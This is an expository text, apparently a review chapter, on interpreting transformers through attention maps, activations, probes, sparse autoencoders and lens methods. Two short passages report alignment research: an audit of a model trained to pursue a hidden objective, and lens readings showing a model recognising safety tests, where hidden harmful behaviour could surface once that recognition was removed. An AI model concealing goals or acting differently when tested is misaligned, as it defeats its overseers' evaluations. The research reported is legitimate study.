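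The colours are not comparable either. Before plotting the weights, Antikainen and colleagues rescaled them so that the smallest became 0 and the largest 1. Attention spread evenly over 512 tokens gives each a weight of 0.00195. If a layer's weights ran from 0.0018 to 0.0022, rescaling would stretch them over the full colour scale, and the layer would look as selective as one with weights from 0 to 0.9.

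A clinician could conclude from XLNet's map that the classification token drew heavily on the positions that hold the age and the latest operation. Most other layers show the same pattern, so this conclusion doesn't rest on a lucky choice of layer. But attention weights are never negative, so the map can't show whether age raised or lowered the predicted risk. It also can't show whether XLNet would have predicted survival for a 63-year-old with the same history.

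We can conclude even less from BERT's map. Each event in the record includes the patient's age, so the input contains up to 38 copies of it. If all 38 copies each received a weight of 0.01, age would have 38% of the attention, but a single laboratory result with a weight of 0.05 would look like the main focus. A clinician who concluded from the map that BERT had ignored age could easily be wrong.

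A general weakness in BERT is also unlikely to explain the error, because the two trained models performed almost identically on the test set. Their reported recall implies that, of the 756 patients who died within six months, XLNet identified 631 and BERT 630. The number of patients whom only XLNet identified is therefore just one larger than the number whom only BERT identified. A figure based on a patient whom only BERT identified, if there was one, could have led readers to the opposite conclusion.

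Antikainen and colleagues conclude that transformers can be used to interpret individual outputs, and that their predictions may become valuable in clinical work. They add that clinicians will need more intuitive displays, and that a tokenizer built for medical records might make the maps easier to read, since both models used standard English tokenizers. These improvements would make the attention weights easier to see, but testing whether age mattered would still require changing the age, as Spaeh and colleagues did with the credit score.

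### Links between diagnoses

Other medical case studies look for connections between diseases. In *Med-BERT*, Rasmy, Xiang and colleagues (2021) trained a six-layer transformer on the diagnosis codes of 20 million patients. In the first two layers, some heads attended only to codes within one visit, and others linked identical codes in different visits. Medically meaningful links appeared in the middle two layers. In the last layers, attention became diffuse and hard to interpret.

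Rasmy and colleagues' main example is a patient with type 2 diabetes recorded at two visits. The earlier diabetes code attends mainly to the code for long-term insulin use in the same visit, while the later one attends to the insulin codes in both visits. The researchers suggest that the model may have learned how visits relate in time. They also show attention maps from two versions of the model, one trained further to predict heart failure and the other pancreatic cancer. Attention converges on related diagnoses in layer 2 of the heart failure model and links relevant diagnoses in layer 4 of the pancreatic cancer model. They believe pictures like these can help people understand and trust the network.

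Neither of those two maps comes from the layers closest to the output, and Rasmy and colleagues chose a different layer for each disease. Using any single row to explain a Med-BERT prediction is also problematic, because the model has no classification token. It makes a prediction about a patient by adding up the final outputs at all the diagnosis codes, so the row for one diabetes code is only one of many that feed into the result. The diabetes example is reasonable evidence that the same code can have different attention patterns in different visits, which is mainly what Rasmy and colleagues wanted to show.

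*Causal Transformer for Learning Embeddings from Structured Medical History Records* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger claim about a smaller model, which has four layers of four heads each. It shows attention in the first and last layers for three patients from UK Biobank, a large British health study. Strong links connect coronary artery disease with systemic connective tissue disease, type 2 diabetes with iron deficiency anaemia, and breast cancer with liver cirrhosis and interstitial lung disease. Earlier medical studies had reported such associations, so Li and colleagues conclude that the model can extract meaningful interactions between diseases.

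They also found that attention weights in the last two layers are larger and more consistent across heads than in the first two, and take this to mean that the last two layers are "more confident" about the relationships. But the size of a weight also depends on how many tokens are in the row. If a diagnosis can attend only to itself and three earlier ones, the average weight in its row is 0.25 whatever the model has learned.

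The published maps also can't show how the model uses information to predict disease risk. To test the risk prediction for a patient who later developed a disease, Li and colleagues use the hidden state at the last diagnosis before that disease first appears. The token for coronary artery disease is not yet in the sequence, so a link between it and connective tissue disease can't be part of the calculation. The link might still reflect a regularity that the model learned in training. To test that, the team could have listed pairs of diseases with and without known associations and compared their attention weights across many patients, including patients who never developed the three diseases.

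### Key moments in a game

Researchers who study decision-making models read attention in a similar way, to find which moments in an episode mattered. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) used a game with three rooms. The first contains a key, the second is empty and the third has a door. The player gets a reward for reaching the door only if it has picked up the key.

Chen and colleagues changed the model so that it also predicts the return, which here means whether the player will get the reward. They then took one successful episode and superimposed the attention weights from all time steps. The weights were high near the steps where the player picked up the key and reached the door. They conclude that the model had learned to associate states with rewards, and that this allowed it to predict the return accurately.

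The mask gives early positions an advantage when weights from all time steps are combined. This could explain part of the peak at the key, but not the peak at the door, which comes at the end. Attention might also rise near any object in the room, so a map of an episode in which the player walks past the key would be a useful comparison.

A second graph in the same figure gives better evidence. It shows the predicted probability of reward as the episode goes on, averaged separately for three types of outcome. Chen and colleagues found that the model keeps updating this probability in response to events such as picking up the key, which shows directly that these events affect the output, whether or not the attention map identifies the mechanism.

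*Multi-State-Action Tokenisation in Decision Transformers for Multi-Discrete Action Spaces* (Moodley, Thambi and colleagues, 2024) studies a shooting game in which the player makes four choices at every step: turning, moving, sidestepping and attacking. The usual Decision Transformer combines the four into one token. The paper gives each choice its own token, so an attention map can show attention to or from "attack" alone.

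In one recorded run, the player fires at an enemy at step 21. In two heads, later states attend to this moment, as do the attack tokens at steps 31 and 32, shortly before the player fires again. Moodley and colleagues conclude that the earlier firing state directly influences the later attack action in at least two heads. They regard this as an advantage of separate tokens, since the original design could not show this influence.

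The model, however, computes each action at the *state* token, before the action tokens for that step. By the time the attack token at step 31 attends to step 21, the model has already computed the attack, so that attention can affect only later actions. To explain the attack, a reader would have to look at the row for the state token at step 31.

The model has eight layers of eight heads, and Moodley and colleagues report that the pattern recurs in several of these 64 heads. They place the second of the two published maps in layer 3 in the text but in layer 2 in the caption, so anyone checking the observation would have to try both layers.

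### A correct and an incorrect process

Wang and Damiani (2026), in *Graph Grounded Cross Attention Transformer Neural Network*, show a failed prediction next to a successful one. Their model generates a complete business process in a single pass. It uses ordinary attention between positions in the sequence and a further attention step in which each position draws on a graph of all the activities in the process.

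They report that both examples had to be valid outputs with enough length and variety, and that one had to match the real sequence exactly while the other did not. To avoid choosing a head, they averaged the first kind of attention over all heads and layers, and the second over all heads in its only layer. This averaging can hide specialised heads.

The correct example has nine steps. Attention to the graph is spread over many activities, so Wang and Damiani conclude that the model does not need sharply focused attention to predict correctly. The incorrect example, from a hospital's records of sepsis patients, has 16 steps and several errors. Attention between positions tends to be higher towards the end of the sequence, but attention to the graph is still higher for the activities that occurred. Even at the wrong steps, the weights on the true and predicted activities fall within a fairly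 narrow range. Wang and Damiani infer that the errors arise later, when the model combines the information from the graph with its other information.

The failed case shows that attention to the true activity does not guarantee a correct prediction. The two examples are harder to compare because they come from different processes with different activities. The shift towards late positions could be typical of the sepsis records and appear in correct predictions too. Comparing a correctly predicted sequence with an incorrectly predicted one from the same hospital would test whether the shift is linked to the error.

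After attention, this model also runs a search procedure that takes the preferred activity at each position and replaces choices that the process does not allow. On the most complex dataset, 34,879 of about 122,000 initial choices were not allowed, and the procedure corrected all of them. An explanation based on attention alone would therefore leave out the step that determined the final output for at least 29% of positions.

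### Choosing cases that could contradict the story

Researchers looking for a clear illustration tend to find cases that fit their account. If a pattern occurs in one patient in five, an analyst who looks through 20 patients has a 99% chance of finding at least one with the pattern. Readers who see only that patient cannot tell that four in five patients lack it.

The cardiac study shows how much a single example can leave out. XLNet's reported recall and precision imply the following numbers for its 11,482 test patients.

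| Outcome | XLNet's prediction | Patients | Shown in the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died within six months | Death | 631 | 1 |
| Died within six months | Survival | 125 | 0 |
| No recorded death within six months | Death | about 3,400 | 0 |
| No recorded death within six months | Survival | about 7,300 | 0 |

Antikainen and colleagues deserve credit for including an error by BERT, but XLNet's false alarms outnumber its correct warnings by more than five to one. Patients in the full dataset who died within six months of their last event were 79 years old on average, compared with 65 for all patients, so strong attention to age looks medically sensible. But if strong attention to age also appears in most of the false alarms, it gives a doctor no reason to trust one warning more than another.

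An analyst who draws the cases at random and publishes all of them can estimate how common a pattern is. If 20 randomly drawn patients all show it, then with 95% confidence at least 86% of such patients do. One randomly drawn patient who shows it gives a lower limit of only 5%. A hand-picked patient establishes only that the pattern occurs at least once.

For rare outcomes, a random sample of all patients would contain few errors, so it is better to sample separately from each row of the table. Twenty patients from each of the four groups would give 80 maps, which is too many for a printed figure but manageable in an appendix. The analyst can also report a number for each map, such as the share of attention on age.

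A matched contrast case addresses the more specific question of why two patients who are alike in most respects received different predictions. For the 83-year-old, the analyst could look for another 83-year-old with a recent operation whom XLNet predicted would survive. If both patients' maps show equally strong attention to age, that attention can't explain why the predictions differ.

The two patients must share the feature being examined. If the 83-year-old were instead compared with a 43-year-old, equal attention to age would show very little, because the value vectors for "83" and "43" can differ and push the prediction in opposite directions.

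Fixing the layer and head beforehand removes another choice. A researcher can look through all 36 XLNet heads on one group of patients, select the head that best separates age from other tokens, and report its maps only for a new group. If the pattern was an accident of the first group, it should weaken or disappear in the second. Writing down the expected pattern in advance also helps, because almost any map of a medical record will connect some pair of conditions that a doctor can relate.

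### What readers take from the pictures

Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested whether highlighted images help people predict what a model will do. They recruited 180 people from a university psychology department's participant pool, none with a background in computer vision, deep learning or language processing. The model was VGG-16, an image classifier without transformer layers, used here to identify birds. Akula and Zhu call the highlighted images "attention maps", but they come from five attribution methods that score parts of an image by their estimated effect on the output. The study is therefore about how people read heatmaps in general, and applies only indirectly to attention weights.

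They assigned participants at random to nine groups, with an average of 20 per group. Five groups saw heatmaps from the different methods. Three saw other kinds of explanation: one based on concepts such as stripes, one on which features must be present or absent, and one on how the image would have to change for the model to give another answer. The last group saw only the model's predictions. After getting to know the model, participants judged which images it would classify correctly.

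The groups with heatmaps did not score significantly higher than the group without explanations. The groups that saw concepts or changes to the image scored significantly higher than the heatmap groups. Participants rated the heatmaps much less useful, at 1.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9, compared with 6.1 to 7.4 for the other three kinds of explanation. But how understandable or accurate participants found the explanations did not differ significantly.

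In another test, participants rated the reliability of three classifiers of different quality, using only images that all three had classified correctly. Heatmaps again helped no more than having no explanation. A doctor is in a similar position when they see a map for a correct prediction and want to know how far to trust the model on the next patient.

The paper's title claims more than these results can support. With 20 people in each of two groups, the experiment was likely to detect only a large difference, of about 0.9 standard deviations, so it could have missed a smaller benefit from the heatmaps. A follow-up on whether people improve over repeated sessions had only eight participants. The design also measures how well people predict the model's behaviour, which, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued, is different from whether an explanation is faithful. Confusing the two is dangerous. In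 a user study by Pruthi and colleagues, attention maps from deliberately manipulated models misled people about whether the models relied on gender.

Doctors reading attention maps of their own patients' records would have relevant knowledge that the psychology students looking at birds lacked. That knowledge could help them notice an implausible prediction or invent a convincing medical reason for whatever the map highlights. An experiment could distinguish these effects by giving one group of doctors the real maps and another group maps from a different attention head or patient. If both groups trusted the model equally and caught equally few of its errors, the maps would be increasing their trust without helping them find errors.

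## Activations: neurons, hidden states and learned features

Attention weights show which positions a head drew on, but not what information it took from them. That information is in the activations, the numbers in hidden states and neuron outputs. Activations are harder to interpret because each attention weight belongs to a known pair of positions, while entry 417 of a hidden state has no label. Analysts can assign a label in several ways, any of which can produce a wrong one.

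### What excites a neuron

The feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, as Vijayakumar (2022) notes in *Analysis of Transformers*. To find out what a neuron in these layers detects, an analyst runs many inputs through the model, records the neuron's output at every token and compares its mean output across token types. The analyst then lists the tokens with the highest outputs and looks for what they have in common.

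Suppose an invented neuron gives these outputs on 1,000 tokens from medical records.

| Token type | Tokens | Mean output | Tokens with output above zero | Output on those tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 600 | 0.10 | 15 | 4.0 |
| Medication | 200 | 0.90 | 40 | 4.5 |
| Age | 150 | 0.05 | 15 | 0.5 |
| Special | 50 | 0.20 | 50 | 0.2 |

The mean is 0.90 for medications and 0.097 for all other tokens together. A simple selectivity index divides the difference between two means by their sum:

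$$\frac{0.90-0.097}{0.90+0.097}\approx 0.81$$

An index of 0 would mean no preference, and 1 would mean that the neuron activates only on medications. By this measure, the neuron looks like a medication neuron.

But the neuron activates on only 40 of the 200 medications. If those 40 are all insulin, the ten highest outputs will be too, and the analyst will call it an insulin neuron. The neuron also activates on 15 diagnoses, but they rank 41st to 55th, so a list of the top ten would miss them. If those diagnoses are all type 2 diabetes, "diabetes" is a better label than "medication" or "insulin".

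A neuron's contribution also depends on a fixed vector in the second feed-forward matrix. The layer multiplies this vector by the neuron's output and adds the result to the residual stream. If the vector is short, even an output of 4.5 changes little, much as a large attention weight contributes little when the value vector is small.

### One neuron, four datasets

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how misleading a list of a neuron's top inputs can be. They ran BERT on sentences from four datasets: two built for language-understanding tests, one from Wikipedia and one from books. For each neuron in the final layer, annotators looked at the ten sentences with the highest activation and noted any shared pattern. A neuron could seem to encode one simple concept in one dataset and a different one in another.

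Vijayakumar lists three proposed causes of the illusion. First, annotators sometimes see patterns that aren't there. Second, each dataset covers only a narrow range of possible sentences, so its top ten sentences reflect what the dataset contains. Third, BERT places sentences with similar meanings close together, and the sentences furthest out in any one direction are often close to each other. They may therefore share a theme even if the direction doesn't represent anything in the model. The illusion also affects combinations of neurons, so switching from single neurons to directions does not remove it.

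Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every proposed meaning on several datasets. An analyst can also sample inputs from the whole range of a neuron's outputs, which would have revealed the diabetes diagnoses in the example above. A label that holds in only one dataset may still be useful there. For example, a hospital could use the label "insulin" for a neuron that reliably tracks insulin in its records, but another hospital would have to check the label again.

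### Splitting activations into sparse features

Neurons may have mixed meanings because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Two numbers can represent three concepts if each concept has its own direction, 120 degrees from the others. Sharing the numbers does little harm as long as the concepts rarely occur together. Researchers call this superposition.

A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that tries to recover the individual directions. The analyst records a large number of activation vectors $a$ and trains the autoencoder to rebuild each one from a longer list of features $f$, most of which must be zero:

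$$f=\text{ReLU}(W_e a+b_e),\qquad \hat a=W_d f+b_d$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. In the standard version, training minimises $\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$, which keeps the rebuilt vector close to the original and few features active. Each feature's direction is its column of $W_d$, and the analyst labels the feature from the inputs that activate it most. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic split the 512 neurons of a one-layer language model into 4,096 features, which human raters found easier to interpret than the neurons.

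Readable features do not prove that the model learned anything. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They then scored the features with a common automated test, in which a language model describes a feature from examples and the score measures how well that description predicts where the feature is active. In many settings, features from the random models scored about as well as those from trained models.

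A random network still passes on much of its input, so a feature that is active whenever the word "insulin" appears can come from the text alone. Since random models also get high automated scores, a high score is weak evidence that the autoencoder has found something the model computes. This doesn't imply that the features of trained models are meaningless. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing results with randomised models and measuring how abstract features are.

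Sparse autoencoders have also failed to consistently outperform simpler methods in practical tests. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features with ordinary baselines on 113 datasets, including conditions with scarce or mislabelled data, and found no consistent advantage. At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) found that a simple linear classifier on raw activations, trained to detect harmful intent in users' requests, generalised better to new kinds of request than classifiers using sparse features. The team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority in its research.

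Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) reply that these tests measure the wrong thing. They accept that a directly trained classifier is hard to beat when an analyst already knows the concept and has labelled examples, but argue that sparse autoencoders are useful for discovering concepts that nobody thought to label. An auditing exercise by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic offers some support. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, and sparse autoencoders were among their tools. Because these teams could also search the training data, the result does not show how much the autoencoders' features contributed.

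Proteins provide a better test because biologists have already annotated many of them. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2025) trained sparse autoencoders on ESM-2, a transformer that reads a protein as a sequence of amino acids. Up to 2,548 features per layer matched known biological concepts, such as binding sites, and covered up to 143 concepts. By comparison, at most 46 individual neurons per layer matched known concepts, covering 15 of them. These matches don't depend on a reader's impression of ten examples, but they don't show whether ESM-2 uses the features. ICD-10 disease groups could provide a similar check for a model of health records.

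### Probes and control tasks

When the analyst has a particular concept in mind, they can test for it more directly with a probe, a small classifier that predicts a label from a hidden state. To test whether layer 6 represents the presence of heart disease, the analyst collects hidden states from that layer, labels each by whether the patient has heart disease, trains the probe on some patients and measures its accuracy on others. Training the probe does not change the model.

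High accuracy may come from the probe rather than the model. If each hidden state still identifies its token, a flexible probe can memorise which diagnosis codes count as heart disease. Hewitt and Liang (2019) designed control tasks to detect this. They gave every word a random label, the same one wherever the word occurred, and trained a second probe to predict it. Because the labels are arbitrary, a probe can do well on this task only by memorising words. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

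On part-of-speech tagging with ELMo, a language model that predates BERT, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy and a probe with an extra layer reached 97.3%. On the control task, they scored 71.2% and 92.8%. Selectivity, the gap between a probe's two scores, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other. The linear probe's result is therefore much stronger evidence about ELMo, even though the two probes tagged almost equally well.

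A selective probe can still find information that the model does not use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, and found that probes recovered linguistic properties useless for the task. In artificial datasets, probes recovered some properties well above chance even when those properties varied at random and could not have helped the model. Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with.

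A negative probing result can be more conclusive than a positive one. If even a powerful probe cannot recover a patient's age from the final hidden state at the prediction position, the output probably doesn't depend much on age. Even if the probe can recover it, the analyst still needs to know whether age affects the output.

### Concept directions in Danish lives

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, combines a probe with a test of the model's response. The life2vec project applied it to one of the largest collections of event sequences used with a transformer. *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2024) turned Danish register records of more than 3.2 million residents from 2008 to 2015 into sequences. A labour record becomes a short string of tokens for features such as income,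 job, industry and municipality, and a hospital record becomes tokens for diagnosis, patient type and urgency. The vocabulary has 2,043 tokens, and a sequence can hold 2,560.

The model, life2vec, first learned to fill in hidden tokens and to recognise sequences with events out of order. The team then trained it to predict whether a person aged 35 to 65 would die in the four years after 1 January 2016. They scored its predictions by their correlation with actual outcomes, corrected for people whose fate was unknown. A score of 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Life2vec scored 0.41, compared with 0.37 for a recurrent neural network and 0.06 for life tables based on age and sex. In a second task, life2vec predicted answers to ten questions about extraversion. It beat the recurrent network on most of them, but by a statistically significant margin on only four.

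Some structure is visible in life2vec's token vectors even before testing whether the model uses it. Each of the 100 income levels starts as an arbitrary symbol, but after training their vectors lie in order from lowest to highest. Three versions of the model trained on separate groups of people arranged the vocabulary similarly, with correlations of about 0.66 between their token distances. The ordering shows that life2vec learned how the income levels relate to one another, but it doesn't show how income affects the model's predictions of death.

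For that, Savcisens and colleagues examined the person-summary, a vector of 280 numbers from which the final layers compute the prediction. The procedure for a concept such as "male" is as follows.

1. Collect the summaries of 3,000 people who fit the concept and 5,000 who do not.
2. Train a linear probe to separate the two groups. The direction at right angles to its boundary is the concept direction $v_C$. The team repeated this 1,000 times on resampled data.
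3. For each of 10,000 other people, compute the gradient of an output with respect to the summary, which gives the direction in which that output rises fastest.
4. Multiply the gradient by the concept direction, entry by entry, and add up the products.

Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, write the last step as

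$$S_C(x)=\nabla g(x)\cdot v_C$$

where $x$ is the summary and $g$ is the rest of the network. With a gradient of (0.3, −0.2) and a concept direction of (0.8, 0.6), the result is 0.24 − 0.12 = 0.12. It is positive, so a small step towards the concept raises the output. The TCAV score is the share of people for whom the result is positive. The supplement to *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* describes an average of the products instead, but its scores behave like shares between 0 and 1.

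| Concept | Score for "alive" | Score for "deceased" |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| Machine operators | 0.13 | 0.95 |
| Skilled workers | 0.17 | 0.95 |
| Mental or behavioural diagnosis | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| Infectious or parasitic diagnosis | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| High income | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| Managerial position | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Random direction | 0.57 | 0.38 |

The published article interprets a score near 0 as no effect, which is wrong if the score is a share. A score of 0.001 means that moving towards "male" lowers the survival output for almost everyone, which agrees with the score of 0.999 for death. The team's 2023 preprint correctly says that values near zero indicate the opposite effect.

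The scores for sex and manual jobs are far from those of random directions. The evidence on infectious diagnoses is weaker than the reported p-value of zero suggests, because their score for death (0.50) is at the edge of the uncertainty around the random score (0.38 ± 0.12). The scores for high income and management differ clearly from those of random directions only for survival.

TCAV uses the gradient to test whether the output responds to the direction, which an ordinary probe does not do. But the direction may not isolate the concept. If most machine operators are men, a probe that separates them from everyone else will partly learn to recognise men, and their score of 0.95 could reflect sex as much as work. Eggen and colleagues describe a variant that contrasts one concept with another instead of with a general sample. Contrasting male machine operators with other men would remove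 this particular confusion.

In a separate test of the importance of work, Savcisens and colleagues retrained life2vec without data on industry, sector, job and labour-force status, and its score fell from 0.41 to 0.38. These data evidently help to predict death, but the experiment doesn't show how the original model used them for any one person.

### Attention and saliency for one person

The supplement also compares attention with saliency for one person, who survived the four years after life2vec had estimated their risk of death at 0.23. The attention scores come from a final pooling step, which forms the person-summary as a weighted average of the last hidden states of all tokens. Each score is the weight of one token's hidden state in that average. The scores do not come from the heads inside the main network, some of which use an approximation that never forms a full attention matrix.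 The pooling weights are closer to the output than most attention maps, but the hidden states they apply to already mix information from different tokens.

The saliency scores use the gradient of the output with respect to each token's starting vector. In the part of the sequence shown in the figure, an outpatient visit and a job in manufacturing lowered the predicted risk, while sick leave raised it. Attention weights cannot show whether a token raised or lowered the risk. The supplement concludes that saliency is the more meaningful score, and cites an earlier study with the same conclusion.

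One person is not enough to establish this. The figure shows that saliency offers an extra kind of information, but not that the information is correct. The supplement's formula for saliency takes the length of a vector, which cannot be negative, so the plus and minus signs in the figure must come from a step missing from the formula. Deleting the sick-leave token and running the model again would have shown whether the predicted risk falls. The main article cites attention inspection as confirming its TCAV findings, which is hard to reconcile with the supplement's preference for saliency.

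### Reading middle layers in the model's own vocabulary

A probe needs labelled examples, but a model that predicts the next token already has a way of turning hidden states into words. At the last layer, it multiplies the hidden state by an output matrix $W_U$, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. In 2020, a blogger writing as nostalgebraist proposed applying this step to earlier layers as well, a method known as the logit lens:

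$$\text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell))$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$, and "norm" is the model's usual rescaling. The result is a ranked list of tokens for each layer, as if the model had stopped there. In Delphi-2M the tokens would be diseases, so an analyst could see at which layer a predicted disease reaches the top of the list. An analyst would learn less from applying the method to life2vec's mortality model, which has only two outputs.

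The logit lens assumes that all layers use the same coordinates. This is often a poor assumption for early layers, where the lists can be unreadable. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for the difference with what they call the Jacobian lens. They measure how a small change to a hidden state in layer $\ell$ would change the final hidden states at the same and later positions, and average this effect over positions and 1,000 prompts. The average is a matrix $J_\ell$, and the lens becomes

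$$\text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

If $J_\ell$ leaves every vector unchanged, this method is the same as the logit lens. The averaging picks out words that the hidden state makes more likely across many contexts, whether or not the model is about to produce them.

Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. When they asked the model to count to five and introspect deeply, it output only the count. In the middle layers, the lens also returned "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, and words about introspection, such as "thoughts". In other examples, it returned words for a bug in code and for the function of a protein given only as a raw sequence. Readings from roughly the first third of the network were mostly noise, and those from the last layers mainly showed the next token.

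Only a few of these word directions are strongly active at any moment. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the set of combinations that a small number of these directions can form. They argue that it resembles the "global workspace" from a neuroscience theory, a shared store that many brain processes can read. They acknowledge that a transformer lacks the recurrent loops that the brain has according to the theory, and they take no position on whether the model has subjective experience.

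Their evidence for this functional resemblance includes interventions as well as word lists. When they suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. In safety tests, the lens sometimes returned words such as "fake", a sign that the model had recognised the test. Removing those representations could bring out hidden harmful behaviour. In another experiment, they trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted, and removing the new representations largely reversed the improvement.

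The last experiment is especially informative because an effect on behaviour in uninterrupted tasks does not follow directly from how the word directions are defined. Each direction is defined by its average effect on what the model writes, so it would be unsurprising if changing one altered the model's reports.

In its basic form, the lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and most of the model's features lie outside the J-space. If an auditor looks for "trick" and does not find it, the model may still represent deception in a form the lens cannot show. The lens also returns a ranked list even when the hidden state contains nothing that words describe well. Readings for open models are available on the website Neuronpedia, so outside researchers can check how often the lists make sense.

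### What activations add to an attention map

In XLNet's attention map for the 83-year-old heart patient, the classification token attended to the positions containing the patient's age. The map doesn't show what information the token took from those positions. A probe applied to the token's hidden state after each layer could test whether the age reached that state and whether later layers kept it.

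Activations also cover the feed-forward computation, which attention weights leave out. In the example of the two drugs that are dangerous only together, suppose attention has brought information about both to one position as two inputs. Each input is 1 if the patient takes that drug and 0 if not. A neuron that adds the inputs, subtracts 1.5 and sets negative results to zero will output 0.5 for a patient on both drugs and 0 for everyone else. The attention weights could be the same whether or not the network contains this neuron.

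Finding such a neuron would not prove that the interaction raised a patient's predicted risk. Another neuron might cancel its contribution, or the final layers might not depend on the direction in which it writes. An analyst has to change the neuron's output and see whether the prediction changes. Activation patching and the checks on attribution graphs are based on this idea.

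## What the mathematics allows an attention weight to mean

The equations of a transformer rule out some readings of an attention map without any experiment. Each weight multiplies a vector whose size the map doesn't show. Other weights could have produced the same output, and in deeper layers the vector may hold content from many tokens. Even an accurate map of one head can leave out most of the computation, which may happen in other parts of the network. Researchers have proposed corrections for these problems, but the corrections are incomplete.

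### Large weights on small vectors

For a receiving position $i$, one head computes

$$y_i=\sum_j \alpha_{i,j}\,f(x_j),\qquad f(x)=(xW_V+b_V)W_O$$

where $\alpha_{i,j}$ is the attention weight on position $j$ and $f(x_j)$ is the vector that the head would add to the residual stream if that weight were 1. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, used this form to show that the weight is only one of two factors. Suppose token A has a weight of 0.8 and a vector of length 0.1, while token B has a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 2. A then adds a vector of length 0.08 and B adds one of length 0.4. The map shows A with four times B's weight, but B contributes five times as much.

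Norm-based analysis corrects each attention weight $\alpha$ by replacing it with the length $\lVert\alpha f(x)\rVert$. To cover a whole layer, the analyst sums a token's vectors across all heads before taking the length, so opposite contributions from different heads cancel.

Kobayashi and colleagues applied this to BERT-base, using the Wikipedia segments that Clark and colleagues had studied. Within a head, the length of $f(x)$ typically varied by about 22% around its mean, which is too little to offset a large difference in weights. But in the most variable head, lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66, so a vector with a weight of 0.1 could contribute more than one with a weight of 0.9.

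Separators that received more attention tended to have shorter vectors, with a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with only −0.06 for ordinary tokens. Measured by vector length, the contributions of separators, the classification token and punctuation were generally small, despite their large attention weights. This supports Clark and colleagues' proposal that heads attend to separators when their usual function doesn't apply. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, although their attention weights were no lower.

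In a translation model, Kobayashi and colleagues paired each English word with the German word that had either the largest weight or the longest weighted vector, then compared the pairs with human alignments. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% using weights and 25.0% using vector length, compared with 28.4% for fast_align, a standard alignment program. Averaged over all layers, using vector length instead of weights lowered the error rate from 68.5% to 60.4%. Because the human alignments record how people match the words, the test measures plausibility more than faithfulness.

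Norm-based analysis measures the length of the vector each token adds to a position, but not its direction. If one token contributes (3, 0) and another (−3, 0), both vectors have length 3, though they sum to zero. A long vector may also point in a direction that has no effect on the next layer. A token that contributes a long vector may therefore have little effect on the prediction.

### Where surplus attention goes

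The short vectors on separators make sense because the weights in a row must sum to 1. A head therefore always passes on a weighted average of value vectors, even where its function doesn't apply.

The model can get around this by learning one token with a high score and a value close to zero. Take ten tokens, nine of which have value vectors of length 2. The tenth has a vector of length 0.05 and a score 6 higher than the others. It receives $e^6/(e^6+9)\approx 0.978$ of the attention, and the head's result has a length of at most

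$$0.978\times 0.05+0.022\times 2\approx 0.09$$

The head adds almost nothing, but its map shows one token with nearly all the attention.

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named these tokens attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They wanted to run language models on very long texts by keeping only the most recent tokens in memory, but the predictions broke down once the first tokens were dropped. Llama-2-13B had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of about 5,158 with the 1,024 most recent tokens, and 5.4 with the first four tokens and the 1,020 most recent. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.6, so the model needed some tokens at the start of the sequence, regardless of their meaning.

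A sink can therefore strongly affect a model's output while contributing little content. Removing it shifts its share of the attention to the other tokens. In the ten-token example, the other nine tokens' combined share would rise from 2.2% to 100%, and the length of the result could rise from 0.09 to 2. A change in the prediction after a sink is deleted therefore doesn't show that the model used the sink's content.

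Two later papers address why models learn sinks. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) compares sinks to a constant term in the attention scores. In its experiments, small models did not develop sinks when trained with a form of attention whose weights need not sum to 1. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) argues that sinks are useful because they slow the mixing of information between positions, which could otherwise make the hidden states in a deep model too similar. The two accounts are compatible, since the constraint that weights sum to 1 can make a sink necessary while the model also benefits from slower mixing.

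Some newer designs give heads another way to do nothing. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each head's result by a gate, one or more numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the receiving position's hidden state. In the paper's comparison, the average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, also from 2025, add a learned term to the softmax denominator, so the weights on real tokens can sum to less than 1.

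These designs make attention maps easier to read, but they also give the analyst a gate value to record. If a head's gate is 0.02, an attention weight of 0.9 contributes only as much as a weight of 0.018 would with a gate of 1.

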